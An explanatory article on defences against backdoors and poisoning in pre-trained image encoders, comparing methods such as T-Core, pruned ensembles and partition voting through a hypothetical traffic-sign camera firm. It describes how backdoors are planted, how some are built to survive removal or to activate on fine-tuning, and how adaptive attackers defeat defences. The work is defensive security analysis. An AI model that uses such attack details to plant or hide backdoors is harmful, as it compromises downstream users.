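I-BAU reduced the success rate of one of the seven data-poisoning attacks to 0.08%, but the model then classified only 15% of clean signs correctly. This was a harsh test because the researchers applied I-BAU only to the last layers, where clean and backdoor features are hard to separate. The result does not show that I-BAU fails for an adopter who can train the whole network. The 14 defences tested did not include fine-pruning, NAD, MIMIC or ANP.

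SSL-Distillation, which trains a new encoder to imitate the suspect one on clean images, worked much better on some tasks than on others. It cut the attack's success rate on traffic signs from 98.1% to 0.5%, though accuracy also fell by about 15 points. With the same poisoned encoder, half the attacks still worked on images of house numbers, which have distracting digits at their edges. An adopter who tests a purified encoder on one task could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how it will behave on another.

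### Building outward from trusted parts

Zhang and colleagues' own method, T-Core, reverses the usual approach. Instead of searching for everything an attacker has poisoned, it looks for a few images and channels that are very likely to be clean and builds the student from those. It has four stages:

1. **Choose seed images.** Train the last layers on the whole untrusted dataset, then examine each class at several layers of the network. Keep images that belong to the largest group at every layer and have the same neighbours from one layer to the next. Take the best 1% of each class.
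2. **Expand the clean set.** Apply confusion training, with deliberately wrong labels for the seed images. The images that the model then predicts worst are almost all clean, so add some of them and repeat until the set is large enough.
3. **Choose trusted channels.** Damage the model's accuracy on purpose by changing only its normalisation settings, which rescale the output of each layer. Then learn which channels do most to restore accuracy on the trusted images.
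4. **Retrain outward.** Keep about 90% of the channels, reset the others to random values, and train those with new last layers on the trusted images. Add more images in rounds, and stop at 90% of the dataset.

In the third stage, the program looks for a mask $m$ that minimises the loss on the trusted images $D_{\text{sub}}$:

$$\min_m\ \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{sub}}} \ell\big(f(g(x;\, m \circ \hat\theta)),\, y\big)$$

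Here $g$ is the encoder, $\hat\theta$ its damaged weights, and $f$ the last layers. A channel with a high mask value helps with clean images, so the program treats it as safe. But the channel could still respond to triggers, so a backdoor that uses it might survive this stage.

Confusion training failed in the earlier test but works here because T-Core only needs it to find clean images. The images that the model predicted best were a mixture of clean and poisoned, so they could not be used to identify the poison, but the images that it predicted worst were clean. The first stage also has to find only a few clean images in each class, and it chose no poisoned images in 212 of 225 tests.

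The next table shows T-Core's results on photographs in ten classes. The encoder attack is CorruptEncoder, which poisons an encoder through its training data. Where the attacks used different triggers, the table gives the success rate of the encoder's trigger first.

| Poisoned part | Accuracy without T-Core | Accuracy with T-Core | Success without T-Core | Success with T-Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
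| Encoder | 82.4% | 72.8% | 58.5% | 1.0% |
| Data | 85.1% | 80.5% | 92.9% | 3.9% |
| Both, same trigger | 82.5% | 81.5% | Over 92% | 4.7% |
| Both, different triggers | 83.8% | 82.4% | 57.5% and 26.7% | 2.0% and 4.6% |

T-Core kept attack success rates below 10% in the main tests with a poisoned encoder, poisoned data, or both with the same trigger. It often raised clean accuracy as well, because it retrains part of the encoder for the new task. On traffic signs with one poisoned encoder, clean accuracy rose from 80.8% to 90.9%. The process took under 20 minutes for 50,000 small images and needed about 5 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a small firm could run it.

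T-Core needs a reasonable amount of data. In one test on a dataset of only 5,000 images, clean accuracy fell from 76.6% to 55.2%. The first stage also assumes that poisoned images are a minority of their class. This is usually true, but an adopter who got all the images of one class from a single dishonest supplier could not rely on it.

The point at which training stops is a more serious weakness. With a trigger blended faintly over the whole image, stopping at 90% of the dataset included 13 poisoned images, and the attack succeeded 5.9% of the time. Stopping at 95% included 88, and the attack succeeded 79.4% of the time. Clean accuracy was almost the same, 87.4% and 86.6%, so an adopter who didn't know the trigger would have had no warning that the backdoor had been restored. Zhang and colleagues recommend tuning this setting carefully, which is difficult without knowing the trigger.

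Another test of T-Core used an adaptive attacker who knew how it chooses its seed images and had access to both the encoder and the adopter's data. When the trigger could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, the attack succeeded 5.7% of the time after T-Core was applied. The success rate rose to 21.5% at 12 levels and 92.5% at 16. T-Core is the best supported of these methods for an adopter with limited computing power and no trusted data, but an attacker with this knowledge and access can defeat it by using a stronger trigger.

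### Backdoors designed to survive removal

Attackers began designing backdoors to survive removal soon after the first removal methods appeared. In *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) designed an attack to withstand pruning, retraining and input pre-processing, and tested it on faces, brain scans and heart recordings. They report that, against pruning, retraining or both, the attack's success rate on images improved by 27.9% to 100%, while the altered model kept its accuracy on clean images.

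In these experiments, the backdoor is already active when the adopter receives the model. *Poison-then-Hide*, a preprint from November 2026, reports a dormant backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning activates, with success rates of up to 97%. Six of the seven defences in its tests did not reliably remove the backdoor, and the seventh, CLIP-Inspector, works only on CLIP models.

Fine-tuning as an extra precaution can therefore do harm. An adopter should test both the encoder and the finished student, and repeat the tests after any retraining. This applies even to an encoder that has already been purified, because fine-pruning and MIMIC both became less effective when training continued.

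### A trigger test that misses the second trigger

Repeated testing still depends on knowing what to test for. Suppose the camera firm learns that an intruder planted a backdoor in RoadBase with a yellow square as the trigger. No clean version of RoadBase exists, so the firm applies fine-pruning to its student. It then adds the yellow square to 1,000 pictures of stop signs. The student classified 950 of them as speed-limit signs before fine-pruning, and now misclassifies only three.

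The intruder also planted a second, undiscovered backdoor, triggered by a faint pattern of stripes. One of the student's last layers contains three neurons, A, B and C, and the next layer outputs "speed limit" whenever B or C exceeds 10.

| Neuron | Clean stop sign | With yellow square | With stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| C | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Fine-pruning removes C because clean images never activate it, and the yellow square no longer triggers the backdoor. It keeps B, which helps the student recognise ordinary signs. Fine-tuning then uses only images for which B is around 4, so it doesn't directly train the student to respond differently when B reaches 15. The stripes may still trigger the backdoor 95% of the time.

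The firm's estimate of about 0.3% for the yellow square's success rate was accurate, and testing 10,000 more pictures would make it more precise. But those pictures would all contain the yellow square, so the test would still not measure the success rate of the stripes.

The firm also cannot try every possible trigger. A square of 8 by 8 pixels has $2^{64}$ possible black-and-white patterns, and testing a million a second would take about 585,000 years. The firm would not need to try them all, because backdoors often respond to patterns close to the real trigger. But the count covers only one size and one position, and it leaves out colours and patterns spread over the whole image. As Kaneko notes, having the weights does not automatically give the firm examples of the trigger either.

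The firm can test the removal method further by planting several kinds of backdoor in copies of another model and applying the method to each. If backdoors with image-wide triggers survive, for example, the method doesn't reliably remove that kind. If every test backdoor disappears, the method probably works on the kinds tested. The firm should list the triggers it used and limit its claims to those kinds of backdoor, rather than describe the student as free of backdoors.

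### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some tasks, a defender can in principle remove any backdoor, whatever its trigger, even if nobody can detect it. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Goldwasser also worked on the 2022 proof that undetectable backdoors can exist.

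Their strongest result concerns inputs made of $n$ values, each either 1 or −1 and equally likely to be either. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products:

$$h(x) = \sum_S c_S \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

Here $S$ ranges over all subsets of the inputs, and $c_S$ is the weight of the product of the inputs in $S$. The result applies if the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, meaning one whose weights are each either zero or at least some value $\tau$ in absolute value. Such functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs.

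An attacker who wants the model to pass an accuracy test cannot hide these weights. If the average squared difference between the model and $h$ is at most $\tau^2/4$, none of the model's weights can differ from the true one by more than $\tau/2$. Every product that matters in $h$ must therefore have a weight of at least $\tau/2$ in the model. A known algorithm can find these large weights by querying the model. The defender then estimates the true weights from its own labelled examples and builds a new function from them. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify which products matter, so the result is essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

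Another of their methods works on tasks where the true answer is close to a linear function. It corrects one answer at a time and needs no labelled examples. Suppose an attacker has chosen an input $x^*$ where the model gives a false answer of 50. The defender picks a random line through $x^*$ and two random points on it, 6 and 8 units from $x^*$ on the same side, where the model gives 15 and 19. The answer rises by 2 for each unit of distance, so at $x^*$ it should be $15 - 6 \times 2 = 3$. The defender repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median, so a few false answers make no difference.

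The linear method resembles randomised smoothing, but smoothing queries the model close to the suspicious input, where an attacker can make every answer wrong. The linear method queries points that are each, taken alone, uniformly random over all possible inputs, so an attacker who made many of those answers wrong would also ruin the model's ordinary accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for polynomials, with a larger loss of precision.

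The proofs assume nothing about how the attacker built the model. They require the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check, and the true labels to be close to a function of the right kind, which the defender usually has to assume. The inputs must also follow a known distribution, but photographs of roads are very far from uniformly random pixels.

Another obstacle is that the basic linear method can multiply errors by up to 20 times the number of input values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the model's answers would have to be about three million times more precise than the answer the defender wants. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that related techniques could one day work on real models. The camera firm cannot use the current methods, because whether a picture shows a stop sign is not close to a linear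 function of its pixels, and nobody has shown that it belongs to any of the other families.

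## Combining several models

If the adopter does not know a backdoor's trigger, no test will reveal that the backdoor has survived removal. Using more than one model may avoid this problem. If an attack affects only one of them, a majority vote can override its output, or the other models' outputs can at least differ from it, whatever the trigger is.

How well combining models works depends on where the models come from. An adopter can build students from different teachers and let them vote, derive several models from one teacher and require them to agree, or keep a single student and compare its features with those of encoders from other sources.

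### Voting across teachers

In their 2018 evasion study, Wang and colleagues suggested that the adopter train several students on the same photographs, each from a different teacher, and take the majority answer. Their attack is tailored to one teacher, so it should fool only the student trained from that teacher. They did not test this defence. They counted only the extra training as added work, but the adopter also has to run every student on every image.

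They were unsure whether the vote would withstand an attacker who knows about it. Someone who can download all the teachers could look for one change to the image that fools every student. Other researchers had already broken ensembles this way outside transfer learning, but they had access to every member's weights.

An attacker who studies only one teacher may also do better than Wang and colleagues hoped. In the tests on detectors of AI-generated images, attacks prepared on CLIP succeeded about 56% of the time against detectors built on Swin. If detectors built on CLIP, Swin and DINOv2 vote on whether an image is real or generated, any two that are wrong give the same answer and outvote the third. An attack that always fools the CLIP detector would then fool the majority at least that often. The adopter needs to measure how often attacks transfer between teachers and choose teachers for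 which they rarely do.

Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, studied what makes ensemble members resist the same attack. They attacked ensembles of three, five and seven small networks with small images, in ten classes, that had been prepared on other networks. Members of the standard ensembles each trained on all the data. Members of the mixed ensembles each had their own share of the data, settings tuned to that share, and a randomly chosen design, optimiser (the rule for updating weights) and learning schedule. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then the share of attacked images that kept their label.

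| Members | Standard ensemble | Mixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% / 31% | 85% / 66% |
| 5 | 94% / 35% | 85% / 67% |
| 7 | 94% / 37% | 82% / 73% |

A further test suggests that the improvement comes from training the members separately rather than from mixing designs. When all the members had the same design, optimiser and schedule, but separate data and separately tuned settings, 60%, 70% and 74% of attacked images kept their label, about as many as with the mixed ensembles. In a regression over all the experiments, separate training accounted for 34.5 points of the improvement, and the other differences showed no significant effect.

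Separate training changed both the data and the settings, so the experiments do not show which of them mattered. There was no improvement on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where the standard ensembles already resisted most attacks. All these networks were also trained without a teacher. Still, an adopter should not assume that five teachers with different designs will resist different attacks, particularly if they were trained on the same pictures.

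Andreina and colleagues also found that averaging the members' probabilities worked slightly better than counting votes, although the difference in robustness was not significant on the ten-class pictures. For backdoors, counting may be safer. Suppose four clean student models each give "stop" a probability of 40% and "speed limit" 30%, while a fifth, with a backdoor, gives "speed limit" 100%. Averaging gives "stop" 32% and "speed limit" 44%, so the ensemble chooses "speed limit", whereas "stop" wins a vote count by four to one.

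### Pruned models that must agree

In *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) built an ensemble that needs only one teacher. Its extra members, called differentiators, each distinguish just two classes. To make one for stop signs and speed-limit signs, they prune the parts of the teacher that respond least to pictures of those signs, then train the rest on the same pictures. Different pairs of classes use different parts of the teacher, so the differentiators differ from the teacher and from each other.

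The program then checks each image as follows:

1. The ordinary student predicts a class.
2. The program picks five differentiators at random from those trained on that class and one other.
3. If all five choose the predicted class, the program accepts the prediction. If any one disagrees, it rejects the image.

The researchers compared this with two of the 2018 defences, dropping random pixels and moving the student's representations away from the teacher's. They used the 2018 attack on a student that recognises 83 people's faces and one that recognises 43 classes of traffic sign. The next two tables show the results.

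| Faces | Clean accuracy | Targeted success | Non-targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.1% | 92.5% | 99.8% |
| Input dropout | 49.0% | 4.8% | 90.8% |
| Neuron distance | 95.1% | 20.6% | 79.0% |
| Pruned ensemble | 91.6% | 6.1% | 8.5% |

| Traffic signs | Clean accuracy | Targeted success | Non-targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.5% | 43.5% | 95.2% |
| Input dropout | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.9% |
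| Neuron distance | 94.0% | 8.4% | 62.7% |
| Pruned ensemble | 92.9% | 5.6% | 8.1% |

The ensemble is the only one of these defences that stops most non-targeted attacks on both tasks. The text of the 2019 preprint does not quite match these figures, giving the ensemble's rates on traffic signs as 1% and 7% rather than 5.6% and 8.1%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) published the journal version as *Defeating misclassification attacks against transfer learning*. Its abstract repeats the preprint's main claim that five differentiators stop over 90% of attacked images and reduce accuracy by less than 10%.

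The comparison is unfair to dropout on faces because the researchers ran it at a setting that misclassified half of all clean faces, whereas Wang and colleagues had kept 91.4% accuracy. On traffic signs, dropout more than halved the success of non-targeted attacks, although the 2018 study reported that the traffic-sign student model behaved much like the face model. Dropout may therefore be more useful to the camera firm than the face results suggest.

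More importantly, the ensemble rejects suspicious images, while the other two defences always return a label. If the ensemble rejects a stop sign, the car gets no label for it, which may be all a non-targeted attacker wanted.

### Why unanimity works, and what it costs

The student may wrongly label a face of person A as person B. A differentiator trained on B and C can only output "B" or "C", and both are wrong. The differentiator trained on A and B would be the best one for checking this label, but the program picks only five of the 82 differentiators for B, so it includes that one about 6% of the time.

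Most of the protection seems to come from requiring all five differentiators to approve an image. If each one independently approves an attacked face with probability $p$, all five approve it with probability $p^5$. The reported success rates on faces imply that $p$ is about 0.6, so a single differentiator's decision on an attacked face is close to a coin toss. By the same calculation, each differentiator approves a correctly labelled clean face about 98.6% of the time. Requiring all five to approve therefore stops most attacks while rejecting few clean images.

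This estimate also suggests why the rule has to be strict. If the program tolerated one disagreement, an attacked face would pass with probability

$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) \approx 0.34,$$

compared with 0.08 under the original rule. When Wu and colleagues tried the more tolerant rule, the attack's success rate did rise sharply, while clean accuracy improved only slightly.

On a single processor core, the student alone took 0.54 seconds per image. With five differentiators it took 2.11 seconds, in which a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 29 metres. Faster hardware would shorten both times, but the camera would still need about four times as much computing with the differentiators as without them.

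Wu and colleagues put the extra storage at 3%, which appears to cover only one differentiator. The figure includes 120 million one-bit tags marking the pruned connections, about the number of connections in the large upper layers of one such network. Choosing five differentiators at random requires having all of them available, one for each of the 3,403 pairs that 83 people make. Without compression, the tags for every pair would take about 48 gigabytes, so the total storage is worth working out before choosing this design for a small device.

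A variant returns labels instead of rejecting images. It runs every differentiator and accepts a class only if all the differentiators trained on that class agree. The researchers report that it correctly classified about 91% of attacked faces and 96% of attacked traffic signs. At about 0.3 seconds per differentiator, running all 903 for traffic signs would take nearly five minutes per image on one core.

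### Attackers who know about the ensemble

The pruned ensemble also worked against attackers who had the student's own weights but did not know about the defence. It cut the success rate of three standard evasion attacks from at least 90% to between 1.7% and 6.7%. This is useful for a camera, because somebody may extract its weights.

Attackers who know about the defence do much better. The rates below are for the face student.

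| What the attacker knows | Targeted success | Non-targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defence | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| The method, but not how much of each layer was pruned | 10.1% | 40.0% |
| Enough to rebuild the pruned models exactly | 26.2% | 80.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the defence remains robust even when attackers know the strategy, which is fair for targeted attacks. But 80.1% is slightly worse than the result for neuron distance against an attacker who had not adapted to it, and even 40.0% is too high for a system that must not misread signs.

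The 80.1% result requires the attacker to reproduce the pruned models exactly, which is demanding. The adopter can make this harder by keeping the pruning ratios secret, as the researchers assume. However, more than half of the differentiators can share the same ratios, so an attacker may not have to guess many. The ratios also stop being secret if the camera contains the pruned models and somebody extracts them.

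### The same teacher, the same backdoor

All of these tests used evasion attacks on a teacher without a backdoor. Their results do not apply to backdoors, because every differentiator starts from the same teacher as the student. If RoadBase contains a backdoor that gives a stickered stop sign the features of a speed-limit sign, the student predicts "speed limit". The program then picks five differentiators trained on speed-limit signs. Each may receive the same false features, so all five may wrongly approve the prediction.

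Suppose each differentiator answers "speed limit" 95% of the time when shown an image with the sticker. Even if their errors are independent, all five approve the prediction 77% of the time. In the evasion tests, attacks usually failed because the differentiators responded differently to the attacked images, but a planted trigger can push all the differentiators towards the same answer.

Pruning may disrupt some triggers, but like fine-pruning, it keeps the neurons that ordinary images activate, and a backdoor can survive in those. Wu and colleagues did not run a test with planted backdoors, which could show how often this happens.

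### How independent the teachers are

A vote across different teachers avoids this problem if the teachers really are independent. Suppose each of five has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor. The probability that at least three do is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{5-k} \approx 0.12\%.$$

If all five models descend from one ancestor, and a backdoor in the ancestor passes to all of them, the probability that a majority is compromised is 5%, about 43 times higher than if the models were independent. The probability is still 5% if only three share an ancestor and the other two are independent, because a backdoor passed to those three compromises a majority.

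Small shared risks matter too. If each teacher's total risk stays at 5% but there is a 1% chance of an event that compromises all five together, the probability of a compromised majority is about 1.1%, nine times the figure for independent risks.

The calculation also assumes that compromised teachers vote together. Three unrelated attackers would probably choose different triggers, so a sticker that activates one backdoor would leave the other two inactive, and the vote could still be right. This makes 0.12% too pessimistic for unrelated attackers. Descendants of one compromised ancestor share a trigger, so common ancestry is more dangerous than the percentages imply.

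In practice, the models may not be independent. A developer's record may not name the model that a teacher came from, so two teachers with different names may have the same ancestor. An intruder who takes over one developer's account can replace several models. Teachers with no common ancestor may still have been trained on the same pictures. For example, Google's InceptionV3 and the VGG16 teacher in the 2019 traffic-sign tests have different designs, but both were trained on ImageNet, so anyone who had poisoned ImageNet could have affected both.

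Defending against evasion attacks requires a different kind of independence, because two teachers without backdoors can share no weights, data or developers and still represent pictures similarly enough for one attack to fool both. Low transfer of evasion attacks, in turn, is weak evidence about whether both teachers were trained on the same poisoned photographs. An adopter who wants protection from both poisoning and evasion has to check the teachers' histories and measure how evasion attacks transfer between them.

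### Splitting the data so that poison cannot spread

Some ensembles guarantee their answer even when part of the training data is poisoned. The adopter usually splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote. In deep partition aggregation, a method from 2020, a hash of each image's contents determines its part, so adding one image cannot move any of the others.

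An added image can affect only the model trained on its part, so it changes at most one vote. The worst change moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, then $m$ added images cannot change the result as long as

$$n_1 - n_2 > 2m.$$

Suppose 250 models vote on a stop sign, with 150 for "stop", 60 for "speed limit" and the rest for other signs. "Stop" leads by 90 votes, so up to 44 added images cannot change the answer. Replacing an image removes one and adds another, which can affect two parts, so each replacement may count as two changes.

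This guarantee also covers a sign with a trigger. If the poisoned ensemble's vote on the stickered sign has a wide enough gap, it must give the same answer as an ensemble trained without the added images. The trigger can be any size, which is a major advantage over the smoothing certificates. The number of poisoned images still matters. In a dataset of 39,000 photographs like the camera firm's, 44 images are about 0.1%.

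Splitting such a dataset into 250 parts leaves only 156 photographs in each, fewer than four per type of sign. The 2018 face experiments suggest that training a useful model from random weights on so few photographs is hardly possible, so an adopter will be tempted to give all 250 models the same pre-trained encoder.

The guarantee against images added to the firm's own dataset still holds when the models share an encoder, as long as those images had no influence on the encoder. But there is no guarantee against a compromised encoder, which can change all 250 votes together. A stop sign carrying the trigger might get 250 votes for "speed limit", and the formula would certify that answer as safe from 124 added images. The original guarantee also fails if the same poisoned web photographs went into both the encoder's training and the firm's dataset, because one photograph can then affect every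 model.

Using several encoders restores part of the protection. If each of five encoders serves 50 of the 250 models, one bad encoder can change 50 votes, so the winner needs a lead of more than 100. The lead of 90 in the example is too small, but a lead of 140 would withstand one bad encoder and up to 19 added images. This calculation, too, fails if the encoders share an ancestor.

### Comparing one encoder with trusted ones

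The Platonic Defense of Chen and colleagues keeps the suspect encoder and uses others only to check it. Its main version compares the encoder's features with those of two trusted encoders, DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP2. Encoders produce different lists of numbers for the same picture, so a small additional network first learns from clean pictures how the lists correspond. It then gives each image a compatibility score,

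$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h, h_k) + \beta,$$

where $h$ comes from the suspect encoder, $h_k$ from the $k$-th of $K$ trusted ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. During training, the network sees lists of features from the same picture and mismatched lists from different pictures, and learns to score the matching ones higher. If a trigger makes the suspect encoder treat a dog as a truck while the trusted encoders still recognise a dog, the score should be low.

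The researchers also prove a limit on errors. If the average scores of matching and mismatched features differ by $\gamma$, and $\kappa$ measures how widely the scores vary, a threshold halfway between the averages makes each kind of error with probability at most

$$e^{-\gamma^2/(8\kappa^2)}.$$

This limit is 13.5% when $\gamma$ is four times $\kappa$, and 0.03% when $\gamma$ is eight times $\kappa$. But the theorem concerns features from random pairs of pictures, whereas an attacker chooses the mismatch. A backdoor that makes a model confuse two similar road signs might produce a smaller difference than one that makes it mistake a dog for a truck.

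The method can also repair the features of a suspicious image. A related network estimates what the suspect encoder's features should have been from the trusted encoders' features. Chen and colleagues tested this on seven backdoors in an image encoder. On average, the attack success rate fell from 99.18% to 3.43%, and the share of triggered images classified correctly rose from 0.60% to 66.49%. Accuracy on clean images was 77.47%, slightly higher than without the defence. The repair was less effective against non-targeted evasion, which still succeeded 36.32% of the time.

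Recovering the right label seems to require the trusted encoders. The researchers also tried repairing features without them by adjusting the features until another network could reconstruct the image. The strongest adjustments cut the attack success rate to zero, but the encoder never classified more than 0.20% of triggered images correctly.

The defence depends on the trusted encoders being clean. Chen and colleagues tested a version with four trusted encoders, after an attacker who knew about the defence had corrupted some or all of them. The results depended heavily on whether SigLIP2 was one of the corrupted encoders.

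| Trusted encoders corrupted | Attack success, SigLIP2 clean | Attack success, SigLIP2 corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | – |
| One | 0.0% | 25.7% |
| Two | 0.0% to 0.5% | 46.2% to 78.2% |
| Three | 3.9% | 67.9% to 96.0% |
| Four | – | 100% |

The defence mostly withstood an attacker who had corrupted the other three encoders as long as SigLIP2 was clean, but it failed when only SigLIP2 was corrupted. The additional network learns how much to rely on each of the four encoders, and here it seems to have relied mainly on SigLIP2. The number of references would therefore have misled an adopter about how many an attacker needed to corrupt.

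An adopter can check for this by replacing each reference's features in turn with features from the wrong picture and seeing how much the results change. The reference with the largest effect needs the most thorough check of its history. For the camera firm, that reference must not be RoadBase or anything built from it.
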